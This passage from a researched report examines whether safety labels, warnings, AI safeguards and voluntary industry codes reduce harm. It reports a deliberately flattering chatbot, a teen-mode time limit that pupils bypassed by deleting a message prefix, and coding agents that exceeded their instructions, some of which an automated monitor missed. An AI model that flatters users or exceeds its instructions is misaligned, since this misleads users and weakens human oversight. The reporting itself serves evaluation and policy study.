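A label can also change which AI system people use without changing how much they use AI. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a small market where 330 participants each made 30 decisions. They judged whether a patch of skin looked cancerous, whether a bank should approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was fake. Participants could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned money for every correct answer.

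Good systems were right 90 percent of the time and bad ones 15 percent. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others received partial disclosure, meaning they saw an accuracy score from an outside test, but one in three bad systems also scored well.

Participants delegated about 60 percent of their decisions when three systems were bad, 48 percent when six were, and 33 percent when nine were. Showing accuracy scores did not detectably change these rates, but it did change which systems people picked. The odds that a participant who delegated would choose a bad system fell by about 90 percent when three were bad and by about 60 percent when six were. Participants also got roughly one more answer right in every ten, so the scores reduced errors without detectably changing use, as a substantive safeguard should.

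The scores helped much less when nine of the ten systems were bad. Four systems then had a high score, but three of those were bad, so someone who picked one of the four at random would have been right only about a third of the time. The researchers expected people to be right about 55 percent of the time on their own. Participants still delegated, and the scores did not improve their results by a statistically significant amount. A badge that every good product earns can therefore be a poor guide if bad products are common and some of them earn it too.

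Another 30 participants faced nine bad systems but also saw a score for the quality of each system's training data, which let them identify the good system with certainty. They delegated 58 percent of their decisions, far more than those with less information, and got about three more answers right in every ten than people who saw only names. Greater use came with fewer mistakes because the AI's judgments were better than the human ones they replaced. These participants would have earned still more by delegating every time.

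These results look more encouraging than those for MyJob, largely because the experiments were designed differently. People in the market chose among ten systems of differing quality, learned at once whether each answer was right, and bore the consequences of their own mistakes. People who were shown MyJob saw only one system and couldn't check it. A head teacher choosing a chatbot is closer to their position, since she may never hear about the answers that harm pupils.

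### Warnings about a flattering chatbot

If reassurance makes people use a system more, a warning might protect them. Lawmakers in several American states have considered requiring warnings on chatbots. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on 2,610 people, who each discussed a conflict from their own life with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified, whatever the user had done.

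One group saw no warning. A second group read in a banner above the chat that the chatbot was AI and not human. A third read that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth read the same warning plus a sentence about the damage such flattery does to relationships and well-being. Each banner stayed on the screen throughout the conversation.

Telling participants that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. Both warnings about flattery lowered trust in the chatbot, made it seem less objective, and made people slightly less willing to use it again (by 0.11 to 0.15 standard deviations). But participants who read a warning were about as convinced that they had been in the right in their conflict as those who didn't, and no more willing to apologise or make amends. They also felt just as understood and validated by the chatbot, which may be how flattery influences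 people.

The experiment could have missed small effects. The researchers decided beforehand that a change of less than 0.15 standard deviations would be too small to matter. The results are compatible with a reduction of up to about 0.2 standard deviations in people's belief that they were in the right, so they do not rule out a modest benefit. They do rule out the longest warning having a meaningful benefit for people's willingness to make amends.

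Ibrahim and colleagues concluded that such warnings may offer a false sense of protection, which fairly describes what happens within a conversation. But total harm also depends on the number of conversations, and the warnings made people a little less inclined to return. If people acted on that, the warnings would reduce total harm even though each conversation was as misleading as before. Like the MyJob label, but in the opposite direction, they would change how much people use a system without changing the system itself. A lawmaker who accepted the warnings as a reason to allow flattering chatbots would lose that benefit.

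### ChatGPT for Teens

The experiments above used invented products or small simulations. OpenAI provided a much larger test on 18 August 2026, when it launched ChatGPT for Teens. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* that the company would try to enrol all young users automatically. Teen mode is a set of instructions, filters and features within ChatGPT, not a separate app or model. OpenAI turns it on for accounts that it knows or suspects belong to people aged 13 to 17.

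OpenAI promised parents "stronger built-in safety protections". Parents who link their account to their child's can receive an alert when the child's messages suggest a serious danger, and OpenAI added eating disorders to the dangers covered. Parents can also choose hours during which new chats start in Study mode, which gives hints instead of answers. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

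Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, was already testing ChatGPT on teenage accounts in July. After the launch, its Youth AI Safety Institute repeated the tests, bringing the total to more than 4,000 prompts. Three child psychiatrists had decided in advance which mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource. The table combines figures from the institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) and *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026), an article by someone involved in the project.

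| Measure | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to crisis prompts that named a hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Replies to crisis prompts that referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Homework assignments completed with Study mode off | about 80% | 100% |

Some protections worked. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play, and its replies more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. Study mode usually guided pupils through a problem if they cooperated, but it often showed a button labelled "Show me the answer". Pupils could also get around the study hours their parents had set by deleting a short prefix from their message.

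Testers created more than a dozen new teenage accounts, linked them to parent accounts, and wrote openly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. No parent account received an alert. Two older accounts, which the testers had used for weeks, produced two alerts each. The two alerts before the launch came three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure, and the two after the launch came within an hour of the testing on that topic. Alerts may therefore have become faster for some families while missing a child who brings up a crisis for the first time.

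The tests cannot show that teen mode caused the fall in hotlines and referrals. The Youth AI Safety Institute acknowledged that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September. Replies had also become about half as long, which makes them easier to read but leaves less room for a phone number. For a parent, the cause matters less than the fact that a product with a new promise of safety offered fewer hotlines and referrals than it had a month or two earlier.

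OpenAI disputed the findings, saying that most of the testing might have ended before the parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). It had told the Institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can arrive. The Institute checked its accounts, found that some had been linked for longer, and stood by its conclusions. OpenAI's objection is serious for the test of new accounts, but it does not explain the changes in hotlines, referrals or homework. ABC News also noted that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it reviews.

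Teen mode can protect teenagers only if it is on for their accounts. Over a week, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to adults, writing about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually stating that they were 13. Fowler reported that ChatGPT never switched these accounts to teen mode, even after one of its replies referred to the user's age. A child who gave a false birth date could therefore keep using the adult version while a parent who had read about the launch assumed that teen mode was on.

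The Youth AI Safety Institute feared that the launch of ChatGPT for Teens would give parents "false confidence". Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media made the same point to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*. Torney said that parents who believed the announcement would expect a chatbot that reports trouble, does not act like a friend and does not simply do a teen's homework. These predictions are plausible, but the testers studied the chatbot and did not measure what parents did.

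Nobody has shown whether teen mode increased teenage use of ChatGPT. There was less room for an increase than at the school in the opening example, because many teenagers already used it. In a 2026 survey by the Institute, 40 percent of children aged 9 to 17 mentioned using ChatGPT. Those who already used it benefit from any protection that works. The risk comes from families who had forbidden ChatGPT and now allow it, and from parents who supervise less because they expect an alert. These parents might take the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong, which could raise harm per use even if the number of users doesn't grow.

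Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida had done so in June. As Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", thus using its visible safeguards to reassure regulators as well as parents. If the states prove their case, they will have shown a gap between perceived and actual risk. To show that the gap increased harm, they would also need evidence that families would have acted differently had they known the truth.

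### Agents that stop asking

Users of AI agents, which can edit files, run commands and send messages, also decide how much the system may do alone. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code ask for permission before many actions. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users approved 93 percent of these requests. It worried that the constant requests had led people to stop reading them. A high approval rate does not prove this, since most requests are harmless and a careful user would approve them too.

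Developers have responded with safeguards that make many permission requests unnecessary. A sandbox limits the files and internet connections an agent can reach, so the agent can work freely inside those limits. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had reduced permission requests by 84 percent in its internal use. Auto mode goes further by having another AI model check the agent's actions and block those that look dangerous. Both safeguards are designed to give the agent more freedom to act, which is one dimension of deployment.

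Users also give AI agents more freedom as they gain experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), another Anthropic publication, reported that new users let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. Although the drop in approvals resembles drivers relaxing as they get used to driving assistance, these users may have moved from approving each step to watching for trouble, which could be just as safe.

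The figures do not show that sandboxes or automatic checks caused the change. Experienced users may have learned which tasks the agent handles well, and people who disliked it probably left before their 750th session. The figures also do not show whether accidents rose, because they measure approvals and interruptions, not deleted files or leaked passwords.

Whether an automatic check reduces accidents depends on how the user supervised the agent before. When Anthropic tested auto mode's checker on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, the checker missed 17 percent. That is a large improvement for someone who had been letting the agent do anything, and such actions would have to become almost six times as common to cancel it. A careful user who had been catching nine in ten of them would be worse off, because the share that got through would rise from 10 percent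 to 17 percent. Anthropic advised against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes systems.

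## Whether voluntary codes change what companies do

A school that cannot test a chatbot may instead check whether the company behind it has signed a recognised code of conduct. This helps only if signing makes companies behave better than they otherwise would. The best evidence on this comes from the American chemical industry, where the law requires factories to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release.

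Companies that write a code together usually have a shared reputation to repair. Nash observed that American trade associations imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public and government considered unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. Lenox (2004) named the main obstacles to such codes in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*. Companies with poor records may join because they gain the most from the good name, which economists call adverse selection. If nobody checks, a member can claim to follow the code and skip the expensive work, which is moral hazard. Others can free-ride on a reputation that their competitors paid to improve. A code can also fail even if every member obeys it, because the procedures it prescribes may do little to reduce harm, a problem called means–ends decoupling.

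Defenders of voluntary codes think the codes can work without penalties because chief executives can embarrass a laggard in a closed meeting, managers can come to see clean operation as part of the job, and companies can share methods that cut both waste and costs. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox test whether these influences are strong enough.

### Responsible Care

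In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so no company could repair its reputation alone. In October 1989, the industry's trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

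The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but it set no targets for results. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without stating how much. As King and Lenox pointed out, a company could meet that requirement by using less paper in its offices. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) reports that the rules on accidents were similar: managers had to write an emergency plan and train their staff, but they did not have to adopt any particular technology or reach any level of safety. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the form. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

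King and Lenox collected pollution reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 factories owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a factory of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each factory by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

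The companies that joined were dirtier than others in the same line of business, as adverse selection predicts. After 1990, they also improved more slowly than non-members. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could have truthfully advertised falling emissions while doing worse than companies that never signed.

The slower improvement might reflect the kind of company that joined rather than the effect of joining. King and Lenox ran a second analysis that controlled for fixed differences between companies, and the gap was no longer statistically significant. But this analysis relied on companies that joined late or left early, and there were few of them, since membership grew only from 130 to 160. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make their emissions look higher. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about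 claiming that the programme did harm, but more confident that it had not sped up its members' progress. Non-members began to improve faster after 1990, while members continued at their old pace, so the programme may have done some good by drawing attention to the companies outside it.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used more data, covering 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, and dealt better with selection. It looked for influences on a plant's membership that were unrelated to the plant itself. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If officials in New Jersey press Dow to clean up a plant there, joining the programme becomes cheaper for the whole company. Dow's plant in Louisiana is then more likely to be a member too, although nothing about that plant has changed.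 Using this kind of variation is closer to running a randomised experiment than simply comparing members with non-members.

By this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase was equal to nearly four years of progress. Pollution intensity, which adjusts for the size of the plant, rose by 15.1 percent, so almost all of the increase came from dirtier operation rather than growth. Unlike the school's filter, Responsible Care seems to have made each unit of activity more harmful, perhaps because members felt less pressure to improve once they could cite their membership.

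The method fails if pressure on one plant directly affects another. The programme would look worse than it was if Dow responded to pressure in New Jersey by moving dirty production to Louisiana, and better if Dow copied cleaner methods from one plant to the other. The size of the estimate also depends on the sample and the method. The earlier version, with 2,735 plants, found increases of 7 to 9 percent in air pollution intensity in only some of its analyses. Neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

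The same two researchers found a much more favourable result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69 percent reduction. A second method, which paired members with similar non-members, gave a figure less than a quarter as large, though even that would save $180 million a year. The result may differ from the one for pollution because an explosion injures a company's own workers and wrecks its own equipment, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. A company that signs an AI code may likewise try harder to prevent leaks of its own secrets than to prevent harm to its users.

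The programme may also have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one chemical company hurt other companies more after a major crisis, and less after the industry began to regulate itself. Fading memories of the crisis could explain part of the decrease. But if the programme reassured people while its members reduced their pollution no faster than other companies did, it was mainly a legitimating safeguard where pollution was concerned.

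### What outside certification added

The industry replied to King and Lenox that it had replaced the old codes with "a modernized management system", according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The association also made outside certification mandatory. From 2005, independent auditors visited each company's headquarters and some of its plants, and every member had to pass by the end of 2007 (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, 2013).

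This seems to be the reform that critics had wanted, but the published version of the same study (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 member and non-member plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible change in emissions due to certification. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) also found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities. If the programme had already prevented many accidents, as Finger and Gamper-Rabindran believe, certification may have had fewer left to prevent.

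What the auditors checked probably matters more. They certified that a company had a system for setting goals and reviewing its progress, but the company chose the goals, so an honest auditor could pass a plant with high emissions. Much of what the auditors certified was also already compulsory by 2002, when government rules covered 75 percent of the programme's original activities, up from 13 percent in 1988.

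### Codes with better records

ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, also relies on outside auditors who check procedures rather than results. Its record is better, though mixed. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, who reviewed the evidence, consider Potoski and Prakash (2005) and Toffel (2006) the two most systematic studies. Both found that certified factories cut their emissions more than uncertified ones. King and colleagues (2005) found a weak effect in the opposite direction. Several early studies that praised the standard relied on surveys in which managers rated the results of their own decisions.

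The contrast with Responsible Care is puzzling, because the chemical industry modelled its certification on ISO 14001 and let companies obtain both in a single audit. One difference is that factories volunteered for ISO 14001, while chemical companies had to accept certification or leave their trade association. Volunteers may be more willing to act on what an audit finds, or they may already have been planning to clean up, in which case the standard did not cause their improvements.

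The nuclear industry's code had much stronger enforcement. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Its inspectors visit and rate every plant, and chief executives see how their plants compare with the others. A poor rating can also raise what a utility pays for insurance. Joseph Rees concluded in a 1994 book on INPO that the organization had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. He also called the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO had twice passed its assessment of a plant to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

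INPO also had few members, and they competed less with one another because the government regulated their business. Few industries share these conditions. INPO's effect is also hard to measure. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries, nearly every company tends to join such a programme at the same time, which leaves no outsiders for comparison. Plants might have become safer after Three Mile Island even without INPO, because the regulator also tightened its rules.

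The US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme shows how easily a voluntary code can get credit for an existing trend. In 1991, the agency asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995. Companies reached the second target a year early, but the agency measured the cuts from 1988, so reductions made before the programme began also counted. Khanna and Damon (1999) judged the programme effective. Vidovic and Khanna (2007) re-analysed it and attributed only a very small share of participants' reductions to it, though other researchers have since sided with the earlier finding. When pollution is falling everywhere, a study without a comparison group could make almost any code look effective.

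### What AI companies promised the White House

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including promises to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and report publicly on what they can and cannot do. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

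The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent and Apple lowest with 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most capable models, took the top six places with at least 60 percent each. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, the files that contain a trained model and that a thief would need in order to copy it. They averaged 17 percent in this area, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

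A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, which doesn't show that the company broke its promise. Companies have good reasons not to publish how they guard their weights, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report anything to the public. Some signatories hardly develop models, so they had few weights to protect. One commitment was to "empowering trust and safety teams", but no document can settle whether a team is empowered. The first seven companies' commitments also covered only models more powerful than any released at the time, so a company that never built one could have ignored them without breaking its promise.

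A high score also doesn't show that the commitments worked. The companies that signed first tended to score higher, but they were also the leading developers, with the largest safety teams and the most to publish. They might have done the same without signing. The same selection problem arose in the chemical industry, but nobody has found an AI equivalent of Dow's plant in New Jersey. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report within about six months on what they did for each commitment, partly to show whether the commitment changed their behavior.

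### Seoul and the AI Safety Index

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a larger group of developers promised to publish safety frameworks that set out which capabilities require which safeguards. This promise is easier to check, since a company either publishes a framework or does not. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published and updated theirs. The Chinese developer Z.ai, which signed in Seoul under its earlier name Zhipu AI, had still not published a framework after more than two years. The index also urged the French company Mistral, another signatory, to publish a full framework.

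The index grades how responsibly companies behave, regardless of what they promised. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. The indicators cover risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale where an A is worth 4.0.

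| Company | Grade | Score | Grade in previous edition | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | No |

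OpenAI's C and its 83 percent on the White House commitments measure different things. Wang and colleagues checked whether a company had published evidence of doing what it promised, while the experts judged whether what it does is good enough. A company can keep a modest promise and still fall well short of the experts' standard. All nine companies did badly on existential safety, which means preparation for systems that match or exceed human abilities. The highest grade in that category was a D+.

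The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their systems approached certain danger thresholds. All four had also once banned military uses of their models and had since reversed those bans. A chemical company that disliked Responsible Care could ignore it or leave the association, but an AI company that wrote its own code can rewrite it. An auditor who then compares the company's conduct with the current text will find no violation.

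Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights. It told Axios that its customers can build in the safety controls they need, and that it is also risky to let a few companies decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Mistral is right that customers control these safeguards, but that does not show that they add them. Axios also noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of the experts share its concerns. The choice of indicators reflects this. One records whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe, and another whether it answered the institute's own survey.

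The five companies that answered the survey hold the top five places. Answering may have raised their grades by giving the experts more evidence to credit, or companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer. The institute acknowledges that it cannot easily tell poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume official reports are truthful.

Public grades could still embarrass companies into improving. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that participation had grown from almost nothing. But there is little sign of improvement in the grades so far. Among the eight companies also graded in the previous edition, one grade rose, three stayed the same and four fell. Two new indicators, on serious incidents and military use, may account for some of the decline.

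### What companies disclose and what they do

Most companies that use AI have signed no AI code, but many discuss the risks of AI in annual reports and policy documents. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) checked 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for 24 kinds of AI risk. Of the 100 largest companies, 32 percent acknowledged none of these risks, and the paper estimates that the figure is 62 percent for the 1,000 largest.

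Companies mostly mentioned familiar problems such as discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy. Of the companies in the sample that develop general-purpose AI, 85 percent acknowledged discrimination but only 15 percent acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Almost no company mentioned the danger of racing to deploy AI at the expense of safety, though experts surveyed by the same team ranked it among the most severe risks. The sample leaves out several leading developers because they were not publicly traded.

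These figures measure what companies say about their safeguards, not whether the safeguards exist or work. A company that wrote one sentence about fraud received the same credit as one that also explained how it prevents fraud. One bank might have excellent controls but keep them secret from criminals, while another might copy a paragraph about responsible AI from a competitor's report. The researchers invited 173 companies to correct errors or supply missing documents, and only 16 responded.

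Disclosure can change what companies do when the law requires them all to report the same thing. Saeri and colleagues cite research on the United Kingdom, which made listed companies publish their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. Those companies then cut emissions by about 8 percent relative to similar companies elsewhere in Europe. A statement such as "we take AI risk seriously" has no fixed meaning, so it can't be compared across companies the way tonnes of carbon dioxide can.

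### Which features made a difference

Outside audits are the most popular remedy for a weak code, but there is little evidence that they work. ISO 14001 and the later version of Responsible Care had similar audits but different results. An audit of procedures can catch a company that ignores the code, but it doesn't help if following the code does not reduce harm. An AI code that requires developers to test for dangerous abilities would have the same weakness unless it also specified what they must do when a test finds one.

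Consequences for breaking a code seem to matter more. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* lists pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation first among the features of effective programmes, followed by impartial checks on compliance. King and Lenox suggested that codes may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in protecting it. INPO's inspectors knew enough to judge a plant, and the regulator could close it. The White House commitments had no inspectors or penalties. The AI Safety Index is independent of the companies it grades, but it depends on them for much of its information. The Index reports that several developers published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, which is consistent with codes working better when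 backed by a regulator.

Rewards can also give companies a reason to comply, but they can weaken oversight. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) describe a Mexican programme in which a factory certified as clean could delay government inspections and possible fines. This makes certification attractive, but it also delays the inspection that might reveal that a factory was wrongly certified.

Responsible Care's critics could test its claims only because a separate law made every large chemical plant report its emissions, whether or not its owner had joined. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no public register of harm comparable to the chemical industry's ten years of factory reports, so researchers have no similar data for testing whether companies that signed in Seoul harm fewer people than companies that did not.

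## Whether voluntary codes weaken the demand for regulation

A voluntary code that barely changes how companies behave can still affect the law. If voters, campaigners or legislators think an industry is already dealing with a problem, they may stop asking for rules. Some industries have openly hoped for this. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) quotes the technical director of the American appliance makers' association, who thought that "the only way to avoid government regulation is to move faster than the government". It also cites a newspaper report that six large Wall Street firms had tightened their controls on derivatives to prevent legal restrictions.

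### Offering just enough

Maxwell and colleagues modeled how voluntary restraint could prevent regulation. In their model, companies first choose how much to restrain themselves. The public sees this and decides whether to campaign for a law. A campaign takes time and money, because people have to learn about the problem, agree on a demand and lobby against companies that are lobbying too. Companies can therefore prevent a law by offering restraint that is worth less to the public than the law would be, as long as the difference is no greater than the time and money needed to win it.

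Suppose parents value the protection from a law on school chatbots at 100, and campaigning for it would cost them 60. If the chatbot company does nothing, they campaign and end up with a net gain of 40. If the company installs filters that parents value at 40, and a campaign would still produce the same law at the same cost, they gain nothing by campaigning, so they don't. They get less than half the protection the law would have given them, but they are no worse off because they avoid the cost of the campaign.

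The more a campaign costs, the less the company has to offer. If a campaign cost more than 100, parents would never start one, and the company would not need to offer anything. If it cost 5, the company would have to offer 95 and might prefer to fight. Several companies can prevent a law in more situations if they agree on a common standard, because each would like the others to pay for the restraint. Maxwell and colleagues concluded that competition authorities should generally let companies coordinate on pollution limits. They also warned that governments could hurt consumers by subsidising their campaigns, because companies might then fight instead of offering restraint.

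In the model, the public can even gain when companies use voluntary restraint to prevent a campaign for a law. Voluntary restraint makes people less eager for a law and companies more resistant to further demands, so any law adds less. But each step of voluntary restraint replaces less than a full step of compulsory restraint, so a campaign would now end with more total protection, and people would spend less on it. To prevent the campaign, companies have to match this better outcome. If a campaign would leave the parents with 50 once the filters were in place, the company would have to offer filters worth 50, and the parents would be 10 better off than if they had campaigned against a company that had done nothing.

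This result holds only if each side's lobbying has little effect on how well the other's works. Otherwise, voluntary restraint might weaken a campaign. If the filters made legislators so reluctant to act that a campaign would leave the parents with only 30, the company could offer 30, and the parents would lose 10.

Two other assumptions in the model are doubtful for AI. The first is that the public knows what the restraint is worth. If parents believed that a filter worth 10 was worth 40, they would stay at home and end up with 10. The second is that companies cannot withdraw their restraint once the threat of a law has passed. A factory that has installed cleaner equipment will probably keep using it, but several AI developers have already weakened their pledges to pause.

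Even when the assumptions hold, the public may not get enough protection. Maxwell and colleagues found that lobbying tends to produce laws weaker than the ideal, because each member of a large public is tempted to leave the lobbying to others. So a voluntary code meets only a low standard if it leaves the public better off than a fight over legislation would. A later model, *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, found that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays. Delays do more harm when the technology changes quickly, since the parents might be waiting for a law about a chatbot that the company has already replaced.

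### What toxic releases show

Maxwell and colleagues tested part of their theory on American pollution reports. Releases of 17 toxic chemicals fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992, although the government did not regulate those chemicals. If companies were trying to avoid a law, releases should have been lower where a law was more likely. To estimate that likelihood in each state, the researchers used per capita membership in two environmental groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council.

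States with more members had lower releases per dollar of goods shipped by the main polluting industries. Pollution could itself affect membership, for example if environmentalists avoid dirty states. The researchers therefore replaced each state's actual membership with the level predicted from its education, voting and other characteristics. This helps only if those characteristics do not affect pollution in some other way, and they might, since states with many graduates may attract newer and cleaner factories.

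The researchers also found that states' release rates converged over the period, except Montana's. They attribute this partly to the publication of factory pollution data from 1989, which made it easier for campaigners to learn what companies were releasing. But the dirtiest factories can usually make the cheapest improvements, so some convergence would have been likely anyway. Investors may also have mattered, since the companies whose share prices fell most when the data came out went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industry. These companies may have worried as much about their reputation as about a new law.

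The evidence fits the claim that companies restrain themselves more when a law seems likely, but it does not show that their restraint prevented any law.

### Asking voters, activists and officials

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested whether voluntary restraint by companies reduces the demand for law. Their experiments covered six issues, and the respondents were members of the American public, environmental activists and government officials. Each respondent read arguments for and against a strict law and said whether the government should pass it, then answered again after imagining that companies had adopted a voluntary programme. The researchers varied how ambitious the programme was and asked about participation by all the companies in the industry and by half of them.

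| Issue | Proposed law | Modest programme | Ambitious programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluefin tuna | Ban on sales | No fishing in 20% of the tuna's waters | No fishing in 40% |
| Car fuel efficiency | At least 60 miles per gallon by 2020 | At least 40 miles per gallon | At least 50 miles per gallon |
| Genetically modified food | Ban | Labels from 2020 | Labels from 2014 |
| Neonic insecticides, which may kill bees | Ban | Free safety training for farmers | Training, and no sales for crops that attract bees |
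| Plastic food and drink containers | Ban | 30% recycled content | 70% recycled content |
| Wind turbines | Ban where birds are at risk | 25% fewer bird deaths | 60% fewer bird deaths |

Some of the modest programmes required little. Malhotra and colleagues considered 40 miles per gallon similar to the existing federal standard, and the insecticides already had to carry instructions for avoiding harm to bees.

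One group of activists was 2,374 supporters of the Audubon Society, a bird conservation organisation. The researchers found another by co-sponsoring an online petition that urged Congress to act on climate change, then emailing 10,710 of the people who had signed it. About 16 percent responded. These people had already taken political action, so a change in their views could affect how much pressure legislators feel.

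Even fairly modest programmes made all three groups less likely to want the strict law, and the effect was strongest when every company took part. This may be because respondents noticed that a law had less left to do, as the public does in Maxwell and colleagues' model, rather than because companies fooled them. For example, if every new car already gets 50 miles per gallon, a law that requires 60 achieves less than it would if half the industry had done nothing.

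The survey's wording may have exaggerated the effect. Before reading about an industry-wide programme, respondents read that companies sometimes "do more than what the government requires". They also had to suppose that every company had taken the promised steps, whereas in practice people see an announcement and have to guess whether companies will follow it. The question about partial participation stated that the other companies would do nothing, which news coverage of a new code might not mention. Asking people the same question again after giving them new information may also have suggested that they ought to change their answer.

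### A shop full of green products

A person could also lose interest in a law after buying a product that seems responsible. Castro Santa, Drews and van den Bergh (2024) tested this in *Behavioral spillovers from green purchases* with 1,985 people in the United States. Participants had $25 to spend in an online shop with 12 products, and ten of them, chosen by lottery, received a voucher for what they had picked. The conventional shop had nine conventional products and three green ones. The three green shops had nine green products and three conventional ones, which pushed people towards green purchases whatever their views. In two of the green shops, the researchers also made some green products cheaper or more expensive than the conventional alternatives.

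Some participants then chose a product from another shop, whose products included an energy-efficient light bulb. The others rated from 1 to 7 how willing they were to sign an environmental petition, pay higher taxes for greater government control of how sustainable companies and products are, and pay more for electricity if it meant cleaner air.

| First shop | Chose the efficient bulb | Support for climate policy (1 to 7) |
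|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 45% | 5.05 |
| Green, usual prices | 53% | 4.69 |
| Green, expensive | 52% | 4.67 |
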